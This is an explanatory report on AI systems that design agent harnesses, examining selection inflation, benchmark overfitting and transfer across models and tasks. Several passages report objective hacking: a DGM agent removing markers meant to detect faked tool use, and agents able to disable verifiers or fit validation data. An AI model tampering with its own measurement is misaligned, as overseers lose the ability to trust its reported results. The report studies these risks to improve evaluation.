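# Benchmark overfitting and objective hacking in AI systems that design agents

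## How AI systems design agents, and the claim that they do it better than people

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results. The model produces text, and the code around it determines what text goes in, which tools the model can call, what information is kept between steps and when the program stops. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that code. Since about 2024, several research groups have given the job to AI systems. A program writes a design for an agent, measures how well the agent does on a set of test tasks, and uses the result to write a better design. The groups report that the resulting agents score higher than the ones people built.

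Such a score can mislead in two ways, both of which result from how the search works. In benchmark overfitting, the design fits the benchmark (the set of test tasks) on which the program searched but does no better on other tasks. In objective hacking, the agent raises its measured score without achieving what its makers wanted the score to measure, for example by interfering with the test.

### A fixed model and its harness

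Engineers call the code around the model a harness, or in some papers a scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large pretrained model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Developers can improve such an agent by retraining the model, which is slow but tends to last, or by changing the harness, which is quick and easy to undo. Searches for agent designs mostly change only the harness.

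The system in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can edit seven parts of a harness: the standing instructions to the model, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that controls context, execution and recovery from errors), written skills, the settings of helper agents, and long-term memory. Most of these are optional. The search starts from a harness with one tool, a shell for running commands, and no middleware, skills or helper agents.

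The choice of harness matters a good deal. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) collects the pass rates of agents that all run on Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 long command-line tasks. The handcrafted agents range from 58.0% to 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top figure from the public code, but the next highest is 75.3%. This gap of at least 17 points between agents on the same model makes an automatic search for better harnesses attractive.

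The goal is simple to state. Call the harness *H*, and let *r* be the reward for one task, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The ideal harness has the highest expected reward over all tasks of the relevant kind. Nobody can compute that expectation, so a search uses the average over a finite set of *n* tasks:

*S(H)* = (1/*n*) × the sum of *r* over the *n* tasks

Much of what can go wrong comes from the difference between this average and the expectation it stands in for.

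### The search loop

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, set out the general form of the search. The fixed model that attempts the tasks is the executor. The AI system that writes new harnesses is the proposer; some papers call it the meta-agent. The tasks whose scores guide the search make up the search set. The loop then goes like this:

1. The executor attempts every task in the search set with the current harness, and the system records the scores together with logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs.
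2. The proposer reads scores, logs and usually the code of earlier harnesses, and looks for reasons why tasks failed.
3. The proposer writes one or more new candidates. These may differ from an old harness by one line or replace it altogether.
4. The system scores each candidate on the search set.
5. The system stores the candidates, or some of them, with their records.
6. The loop repeats until the budget runs out, and the system returns the candidate with the highest *S(H)* on the search set.

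Careful experiments use two further sets of tasks. Scores on a validation set help to choose among candidates and can reveal a design that has merely adapted to the search set. A held-out set is used only for the final measurement. Some papers use "validation data" to mean the set that guides the search, which this report calls the search set.

The information a proposer sees makes a large difference to its results. Lee and colleagues ran their search on text classification three times, giving the proposer different information each time. When it saw only the code and scores of earlier candidates, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy and the best 41.3%. With summaries written by a language model, the median hardly changed and the best fell to 38.7%. With the complete logs, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%. These scores are on the search set, so they measure how well the search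 improves performance on that set, not how well the result generalises. The logs that let a proposer diagnose a bad retry rule also contain the benchmark's tasks in detail, so a proposer can also use them to fit its design to those tasks.

### Who edits what

The main systems differ in which program does the editing and which parts lie beyond its reach.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, named the field, which most people shorten to ADAS. In their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a proposer writes new agents but never changes itself. The proposer is GPT-4o. It works in a Python framework of fewer than 100 lines and writes each agent as a single function that takes a question and returns an answer by calling a weaker model, GPT-3.5. An archive holds every agent so far with its score, and normally starts with handmade designs such as chain-of-thought, in which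 the model reasons step by step before it answers. In each round, the proposer reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code, reviews it twice for novelty and mistakes, and gets up to five chances to repair code that crashes. The new agent then joins the archive. A search lasts 25 or 30 rounds, and one run cost about $300 to $500.

The best agent this search found for ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, writes five candidate programs for each puzzle and discards any that fail all the worked examples. It then collects comments on the remaining programs from one simulated human reader and three simulated experts, revises each program three times, and asks for a final answer based on the best three. A count of the steps in the published code gives up to 41 model calls per puzzle, compared with one for plain chain-of-thought.

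*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, in which the agent is its own proposer. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the DGM makes each change and then tests it. It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. It uses the parent's benchmark logs to write a request for one new feature, which the parent then implements in its own code as it would any other programming task.

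Testing happens in stages because full tests are expensive. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and only agents that solve over 40% of those 60 and rank among the top two in the archive go on to 200. Every version that runs and can still edit code stays in the archive, even weak ones, since a later version may build on an idea that did not raise scores at first. This happened in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, where scores dipped twice. The run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The agent could not change the underlying model, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

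The DGM assumes, as its makers say, that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible when both jobs are programming, but much less so for an agent that reviews papers. The step that turns logs into a feature request is also written by hand for coding, and the DGM cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It puts the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program that can edit all of itself, so the improvement procedure can also improve. In the paper's runs, the procedure gained a persistent memory and a way to track performance across versions. Evaluation stayed fixed, as did parent selection in the main experiments.

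Hyperagents also includes a small test of whether AI systems are better than people at designing the procedure that designs agents. It compares the self-edited procedure with a DGM that people had customised for each field. On held-out tasks, the self-edited procedure had a median score of 0.710 against the DGM's 0.590 for predicting which papers a conference accepted, and 0.372 against 0.348 for designing the reward that trains a simulated robot. Neither difference was statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

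Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) again use a separate proposer, as ADAS did, but a far stronger one, and they work on harnesses for long practical tasks. In Meta-Harness the proposer is Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. It gets a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier candidate, and it can build on any of them. In the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run scores about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got good enough.

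AHE is more regimented, dividing the work among three agents that all run on GPT-5.4. One attempts the tasks, one reads the logs and reports why tasks failed, and one edits the harness. Each edit comes with a written prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break. The next round checks the prediction and reverses edits that did not work. The predictions were reliable for fixes but poor for breakages. Lin and colleagues also made the verifier (the code that decides whether a task has passed), the logs and the model settings read-only. They note that an agent free to modify everything could disable the verifier, switch to another model or raise the reasoning budget.

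*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a newer system in which a model edits its own harness, with no outside proposer, while training also changes its weights. It is hard to attribute such a system's gains to the harness alone, which is a reason to use fixed models when studying design.

### The argument from the history of machine learning

The people who build these systems expect search to eventually outperform hand design because, as Hu and colleagues write of the history of machine learning, "hand-designed solutions are eventually replaced by learned solutions". Their first example is computer vision. Researchers once wrote rules by hand for picking out edges and shapes in an image, such as the HOG features of 2005, and later replaced them with features that neural networks learned from data. Hu and colleagues add that the best image networks of their kind now have layouts found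 by automatic search, and that some learned training objectives outperform most handmade ones.

Sakana AI makes the same inference in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, its announcement of that system. It cites what it calls a clear trend, that "AI systems that rely on learning ultimately outperform those designed by hand", and suggests that Darwin Gödel Machines could soon outperform hand-designed systems too. Lee and colleagues see their own results as another case of this trend.

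The argument behind all three comes from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper, while the knowledge that researchers build in by hand does not grow with it. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the methods that keep doing best.

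This is a respectable forecast but weak evidence about any particular agent found by search. Sutton's argument is about what happens as computation grows over somewhat longer than a typical research project, and it doesn't settle whether people or AI systems design better agents at a given budget this year. The analogy with vision is also loose, because image networks learned from very large collections of examples, whereas the ADAS searches scored their candidates on 128 questions, or on 32 in science and 20 for the ARC puzzles. With so few tasks, a search can much more easily find an agent that works only on those tasks.

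The searched designs also rely on human work. ADAS normally starts its archive with handmade agents, and its instructions encourage the proposer to draw on published papers about agents. On TerminalBench-2, Meta-Harness started from two strong handmade harnesses and reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two. This looks more like automated engineering on top of human work than like a network learning features from scratch. It could still be very useful, but the historical trend supports it less than its proponents suppose.

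### What the ADAS search achieved

The claim therefore has to be judged by results. The ADAS paper is a good place to start because Hu and colleagues tested the agents on held-out questions. They used 800 questions in each of three fields and 166 in science, and ran the science questions five times. They compared the agents found by the search with seven published techniques, all running on GPT-3.5. The table gives the best of the seven in each field. The reading result is an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

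| Field (benchmark) | Best handcrafted agent | Searched agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 14.4 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 3.0 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large. In the other two fields the intervals overlap, so the advantage may be small or absent. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked knowledge that the harder questions require and that no harness can supply. They expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

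In the same paper, Hu and colleagues repeated the searches with an empty archive instead of starting from handmade designs. The resulting agents still beat every handcrafted one on average score, which is evidence in favour of search. But in mathematics, the search with the empty archive reached 67.5%, some 14 points above the search that started with handmade designs. They suspect that the empty archive encouraged wider exploration, but results may also vary a lot from one search to the next. Either way, the difference between the two searches was about as large as the whole advantage over handcrafted agents.

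### Five premises

Getting from a table like this to the claim that searched designs reliably beat handcrafted ones takes several further steps. Some critics have already objected to particular steps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, complain that earlier studies searched and reported on the same benchmark, and that they left out simple methods with the same budget. Ding and colleagues add that a higher total score does not reveal what changed in the agent. Laid out in full, the claim needs five premises:

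1. The winning score is more than luck. Language models give different answers from one run to the next, so every score is noisy, and the loop returns the highest of dozens of noisy scores.
2. The gain carries over to new tasks. ADAS passes a first test here, since its scores come from held-out questions. AHE raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, against 71.9% for the handcrafted agent Codex, but on the same 89 tasks that guided the search. The Meta-Harness result on that benchmark has the same limitation.
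3. The gain exceeds what the same computation would buy a simpler design. An agent that makes 41 model calls per puzzle should at least beat a plain agent that makes 41 attempts and picks the most common answer.
4. The agent has not altered its own measurement. Lin and colleagues locked the verifier for this reason, and Sakana AI reported that a DGM agent once removed the markers that its makers used to detect faked tool use.
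5. The handcrafted comparison is fair. The seven techniques in the ADAS comparison are general recipes from the literature. An agent that a skilled team has tuned for months on one benchmark, with the same model and the same budget, would be a harder opponent.

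## How choosing the best of many trials inflates a score

A search for agent designs scores dozens of candidates on a small set of tasks and returns the one with the highest score. Trusting that score assumes it reflects more than luck. If 80 people each toss a fair coin 60 times, the luckiest will typically get about 39 heads but should expect only 30 the next time. Luck can raise the winning design's score in the same way. Selection inflation is the amount by which the best of many noisy scores overstates the winning design's true quality.

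Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design aircraft wings, credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler and notes that the inflation in the score grows with the number of candidates and the variance of the errors.

### A worked example

Suppose that *K* designs all have the same true solve rate *q*. Each design's score is *q* plus a chance error of typical size *s*, the standard error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score exceeds *q* on average by

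selection inflation = *s* × *m(K)*

where *m(K)* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It is 0 for one design, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.4 for 80.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the standard error of a score is *s* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the true pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. If 80 designs each truly solve 40% of tasks, the standard error is about 6.3 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. The highest score therefore overstates that design's true pass rate by about 15 points on 60 tasks and about 8 points on 200.

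The number of tasks affects the inflation much more than the number of designs does. With 60 tasks, trying 40 designs instead of 80 lowers the inflation by less than 2 points, whereas using four times as many tasks halves it.

### Why the real figure is usually smaller

The example is too pessimistic for two reasons. All candidates attempt the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score and has little effect on which design wins. The designs also differ in true quality, so the winner often scores highest because it is better.

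*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula that allows for both. Let *e* be the typical size of the error not shared with other candidates, and *d* the spread of true quality among candidates. The inflation is *m(K)* × *e*²/√(*d*² + *e*²), which reduces to the simple formula when all designs are equally good. In the paper's experiments, roughly half of the error variance in a candidate's measured gain was shared by all candidates in a round. If the same holds for the 80 designs on 60 tasks, and the designs' true solve rates vary by about 6 points, the inflation falls from 15 points to about 6.

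Both the choice of tasks and chance variation between the model's attempts can introduce error into a score. Running the agent again on the same tasks shows only the variation between attempts, so new tasks are needed to check whether a design scored well because it happened to suit the original set.

Agents' scores vary substantially between runs by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks with three models and two harnesses. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the model's randomness setting at zero. They used 500 tasks. With only 60, the same noise per task would produce a standard deviation of more than 4 points.

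### How much inflation researchers have measured

Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. The system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a search set of tasks. When that set had 16 tasks, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

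Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves prompts. When it started from a prompt it had already optimised and chose between prompts using 16 tasks, its own scores implied gains of 25.0 points on each of two benchmarks. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's makers published results from separate test sets, so this does not undermine their figures. None of these experiments involved agents or code, but Hu and Tang's formula implies more inflation where extra randomness affects each candidate separately.

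*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares three methods of searching for agent designs, including the ADAS algorithm, on questions from the AIME mathematics competition. The searches chose designs by their scores on the 2024 questions, with three attempts per question, and the final test used the 2025 questions. Every design found by search scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions. Those questions may well be harder, but a simple majority vote, which no search had selected for its score, lost only about 5 points. The selected designs also scored lower when they were run ten times on the 2024 questions, so part of their original score came from chance variation between runs.

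An inflated score can also stall a search. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) lists three harnesses that scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search accepted them, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. In another run, one candidate scored so high by luck that the search rejected the next eight.

### What luck can explain in the DGM's results

The DGM scores agents on SWE-bench in stages, and only the strongest go on from 60 tasks to 200. This is a sensible response to noise because it saves the longest tests for agents that might win. Some inflation remains because the 200-task score includes the 60 tasks used to select the agent. If luck added 15 percentage points to an agent's score on those 60 tasks, it would still add 4.5 points to its 200-task score.

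Luck cannot account for the DGM's main result, however, which was a rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. If 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved nothing and every agent still solved 20% of tasks, the best of the 80 would score about 27% on 200 tasks. Subtracting the worked example's full 8 points still leaves a rise of more than 20 points. The starting score is also uncertain, but only by a few points. The winning agent also beat the original in later tests with other models and on another benchmark.

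The DGM's second search shows this inflation. It used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, and scored its agents on at most 50 tasks. The winner reached 38.0%, compared with 14.0% for the original agent. When Zhang and colleagues ran both on the full benchmark, the winner scored 30.7% and the original agent 14.2%. The winner lost 7.3 points, while the original agent, which had not been selected for its score, barely changed. The simple formula gives an inflation of nearly 16 points for 80 equally good designs on 50 tasks, about twice the observed loss. This is only one case, and the loss on unused tasks was probably somewhat larger, because the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks. The winner's lead over the original agent shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5, which is still a large gain.

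Bjarnason and colleagues warn that improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise, even before any selection. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which describes another harness search, reports a best validation score of 71.5% after three candidates per benchmark and 74.2% by round 15. The best score so far cannot fall as more candidates are tried. If there was one candidate per round, all were equally good, and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best of 15 would beat the best of three by 2.7 points on average, which equals the whole reported rise. The paper also reports scores on separate test tasks, which are better evidence. On TerminalBench-2, Meta-Harness scored 76.4% and the better of its starting harnesses scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks out of 89.

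The remedy is to measure the winner again on tasks not used in the search. Hu, Lu and Clune did this for ADAS, so selection inflation does not explain their large gains in reading and mathematics. The new test must be fairly large, though. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused tasks, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 questions, counting repeats, for a final result. During the search, they suggest retesting only the top fifth of candidates, which they estimate costs half as much as testing all of them more thoroughly. With this change and a more robust way of comparing candidates, their simplest search found a design that held up on the test questions.

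*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the quality of one search's winner from the average quality of the winners that repeated searches would return. The claim that searched designs *reliably* beat handcrafted ones is about that average, so even a good measurement of one winner can't establish it. Testing it properly means repeating whole searches, which is slow when one run takes two weeks.

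### When the proposer learns from the search set

The calculations so far assume that the proposer writes candidates without seeing any results. In practice, it reads scores and logs before writing the next design, so each new design can carry information about the search set. If a retry rule happens to help on three of the 60 tasks, the proposer may keep it and build on it. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of data. Each further round therefore adds another chance of a lucky score and can also steer the search towards peculiarities of the set.

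*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, explains that there is little cause for concern about inflated scores if researchers design all their models in advance and test them together on at least 10,000 examples. This no longer holds once earlier results influence later designs.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a held-out set can inflate a score. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Following a common procedure, their simulated analyst checked which attributes correlated with the labels in both the training set and the held-out set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the 10,000 held-out examples.

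The same paper limits the possible error by counting the bits of information about the test set that reach the designer. If *k* bits reach it, the designer can end up with at most 2^*k* different designs. A standard bound then applies to all of them at once, so with 95% probability, no score on *n* tasks is wrong by more than √((*k* ln 2 + ln 40)/(2*n*)). For 200 tasks, this is about 10 points when nothing leaks and 43 points when 100 bits leak. At around 570 bits, or about 70 characters of ordinary text, it passes 100 points, and a proposer reads whole files of logs. The bound then cannot rule out overfitting, though that does not prove overfitting happened.

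Dwork and colleagues also designed a held-out set that analysts can safely reuse. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a design's results on the training and held-out sets. It returns only the training result if the two roughly agree, and the held-out result with random noise added if they differ. It stops returning results after a fixed number of disagreements. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels.

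### Why years of reuse did little harm elsewhere

Machine learning researchers have tuned their models on the same public test sets for years, but most of the predicted overfitting has not appeared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the newer models had merely fitted the old tests, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

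In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests. Contestants see their score on one part of the test set during the contest, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. Some contests drew up to 35,000 submissions, but the effect of overfitting was typically below one point, even among the top entries.

Results are more mixed for automated search over training settings, which is closer to harness search. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, found no such overfitting in about 60% of runs.

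### Does the reassurance extend to a proposer that writes code?

The good record of reused benchmarks extends only in part to agent harnesses. One explanation for that record is that successive models make similar predictions, so thousands of submissions amount to far fewer independent tries. The same probably applies to harnesses that share a model and are derived from one another.

The most obvious difference is test set size. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. The outliers they set aside as unreliable included contests with test sets of 90, 100 and 209 examples. Harness searches routinely use sets of that size.

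A harness proposer also gets far more information than a Kaggle contestant, who receives only one score per submission and never sees the right answers. The proposer may read every step of every attempt, and it can write what it has read into the harness as an instruction or a rule.

The closest experiment suggests that access to the validation examples matters a great deal. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed machine-learning models for eight datasets, nearly all with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. Agents that saw only scores did not overfit, even over several hundred rounds. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did just as well. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some datasets, they also shrank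 the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

This was a deliberate stress test, and a harness proposer with a fixed model cannot retrain that model on the test examples. But harness search is like the stress test in the two ways that matter most here, because the proposer reads the examples and there are few of them. So the good record of Kaggle and ImageNet is no reason to trust a harness's score on its own search set.

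## Do searched designs work on new models, benchmarks and tasks?

Even when a gain isn't due to chance, it may not carry over, because the design may suit one benchmark or language model and help little with others. Researchers test for this by freezing the finished design and then changing the tasks, the benchmark or the model that runs inside it.

### The DGM's transfer tests

The DGM provides some of the best evidence in favour of searched designs. In the main runs by Zhang and colleagues, the solve rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 exercises, the starting agent solved 32 (14.2%) and the winning agent 69 (30.7%). These totals include 50 exercises used to guide the search. If both agents did as well on those 50 as they had during the search, the starting agent solved 25 of the other 175 (14.3%) and the winning agent 50 (28.6%), so the score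 doubled on exercises that the search had never used.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the evolved agents with other models, and tested agents evolved on each of the two benchmarks on the other. The table adds a standard error to each gain, calculated as √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*), where *a* and *b* are the two solve rates and *n* is the number of tasks. A gain of less than about two standard errors may well be due to chance.

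| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 ± 4.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 ± 4.4 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 ± 4.2 |
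| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 ± 4.4 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 ± 4.5 |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting Polyglot score of 14.2%, a gain of nearly four standard errors. This test changed the model as well as the benchmark, because the SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the starting score was measured with o3-mini. The agent also scored within four exercises of the one evolved on Polyglot itself, which would be very unlikely if its harness only fitted the quirks of SWE-bench.

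The result is more useful because the DGM had an obvious way to overfit. The model that reads the logs and suggests the next feature also sees SWE-bench's hidden tests for the failed task. Its instructions are to suggest improvements that are not specific to any repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers when they inspected the changes. The Polyglot test is stronger evidence against overfitting than the instructions or the inspection, since memorised SWE-bench answers would not help there.

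Transfer in the other direction, from Polyglot to SWE-bench, was much weaker. The agent scored 24.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. That score corresponds to 49 of 200 tasks and to no whole number out of 60 or 500, so the test almost certainly used 200. With that many tasks, the gain is barely larger than its standard error. This standard error is slightly too high because it ignores the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. But even at the lowest rate of chance variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, that variation alone gives the difference between two runs on 200 tasks a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so the gain is within noise. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so a search on them may have done little to favor the abilities that SWE-bench requires.

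Changing only the model produced mixed results. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent clearly helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably helped o3-mini. On Polyglot, a design that had raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point. These Claude gains are indistinguishable from no gain, though Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as a sign that the improvements generalise across models.

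In another test, a DGM that searched only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one that searched on all the languages. It also beat Aider, a handcrafted agent, in those other languages.

### How much room the starting agent left

The DGM's starting agent was deliberately simple. Its editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files. The search added tools to view selected lines and replace selected text, and later had the agent make several attempts and use a model to choose the best. These are sensible improvements, but a competent engineer would have included the first two from the start.

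Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting agent, slightly less than its predecessor, but 59.5% with the evolved one. The model could evidently solve most of the tasks once it had usable tools. This suggests that the 40.5-point gain reflects the weakness of the starting agent at least as much as the quality of the evolved one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a search in which the original agent wrote all the changes and never got better at writing them. It still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points compared with 30 for the full DGM. A simpler search therefore achieved much of the improvement. The full run cost about $22,000 and each simpler version about $10,000.

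None of this makes the transfer results false. A good editing tool transfers because it is useful on nearly every programming task. But the results come from searches that started with bare agents, so they don't establish that a search can improve an agent that is already good.

### Tests on earlier and later systems

Hu and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024, with GPT-3.5 and other models of the time. They took the three best agents that ADAS had found for MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages, and ran them unchanged on other benchmarks. On GSM8K the three agents scored between 64.5% and 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best handcrafted agent. On GSM-Hard they scored between 27.6% and 31.2%, compared with 18.0%. These gains are far too large to be due to chance. However, all three benchmarks test the same kind of task, because MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems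 and GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

Less of the gain carried over outside mathematics. In reading comprehension, the best of the mathematics agents scored 71.9, against 65.8 for the best handcrafted agent and 79.4 for the agent that ADAS had found for reading. The mathematics agent's lead over the handcrafted agent was a little under half the reading agent's lead. On MMLU, which covers many subjects, the three mathematics agents scored 62.4%, 67.0% and 64.8%, and the best handcrafted agent scored 65.9%, so there was no measurable gain.

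Hu and colleagues also moved three agents found for the ARC puzzles from GPT-3.5 to other models. On each model, at least one of the three beat every handcrafted agent. With Claude Sonnet, the best of the three scored 48.3%, against 39.3% for the best handcrafted agent. In practice, though, people have to choose an agent before seeing such results. The agent with the highest GPT-3.5 score beat the best handcrafted agent on GPT-4, by 30.0% to 23.0%, but scored slightly below the best handcrafted agent on Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. The test used only 60 puzzles, and Hu and colleagues had picked the three agents by their scores on those same puzzles.

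A more demanding test comes from a successor to the DGM. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, changed how the search picks the agents that will modify themselves. The DGM favours agents with high scores of their own. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) favours agents whose descendants do well, and estimates an agent's promise as

promise = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

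On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this estimate correlated at 0.78 with the score of an agent's best later descendant, compared with 0.29 for the DGM's measure. At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its solve rate, a measure that penalizes agents with few test results. This should reduce selection inflation.

HGM searched on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench that the DGM also used. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. To test transfer, Wang and colleagues took the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and removed the 93 that also occur in SWE-bench Verified. On the remaining 207, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. This 5.3-point gain is about two-thirds of the gain on the search tasks, but it is only 1.1 standard errors above zero.

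On these unseen tasks, the HGM agent solved 83 and the handcrafted SWE-agent solved 82 (39.6%) with the same model. With GPT-5, the HGM agent scored 48.8%, again one task ahead of SWE-agent, which scored 48.3% with a different model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level design, which seems fair. It is evidence that a searched agent can match a good handcrafted one on new tasks, but not that it does better.

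### A search that rejects task-specific edits

By 2026, several groups were building searches to prevent overfitting, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found no held-out gain from harness search on Terminal-Bench. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated search from testing more strictly than usual. Its system, HarnessCompass, searched on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks and used the other 450 only for the final test.

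Its main safeguard is a gate that every edit must pass. An edit may not name a task, a test or a private function of the program under repair, and it may not contain code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. It must state a general principle and when it applies. For example, the proposer may not record that a certain formatting function needs a wider rule, but it may record that when a shared function feeds a wrong value to several others, the agent should repair the shared function. The gate also keeps advice out of executable code, where a badly chosen trigger could make the advice appear during unrelated tasks. The gate is implemented through the proposer's instructions, so it depends on the proposer following them.

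HarnessCompass adds two steps. After a failure, the agent reports what hindered it, once before learning the result and once after, and the system discards complaints that the logs do not support. The search then develops two versions of the harness in parallel, one with changes to tools and control code and the other with changes to instructions and memory. The system keeps the better version and adds useful edits from the other.

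With GPT-5.4, HarnessCompass raised the score on the search tasks from 54.0% to 66.0% and on the held-out tasks from 51.6% to 60.4%. The held-out gain of 8.8 points is about 2.7 standard errors and 73% of the search gain. AHE, starting from the same harness, gained 9.0 points on the search tasks but only 3.1 on the held-out tasks, or 34% of its search gain. It also needed 20 rounds, while HarnessCompass needed five. The 73% and 34% figures are rough because one search task is worth two points, but HarnessCompass appears to retain much more of its search gain on held-out tasks than AHE does.

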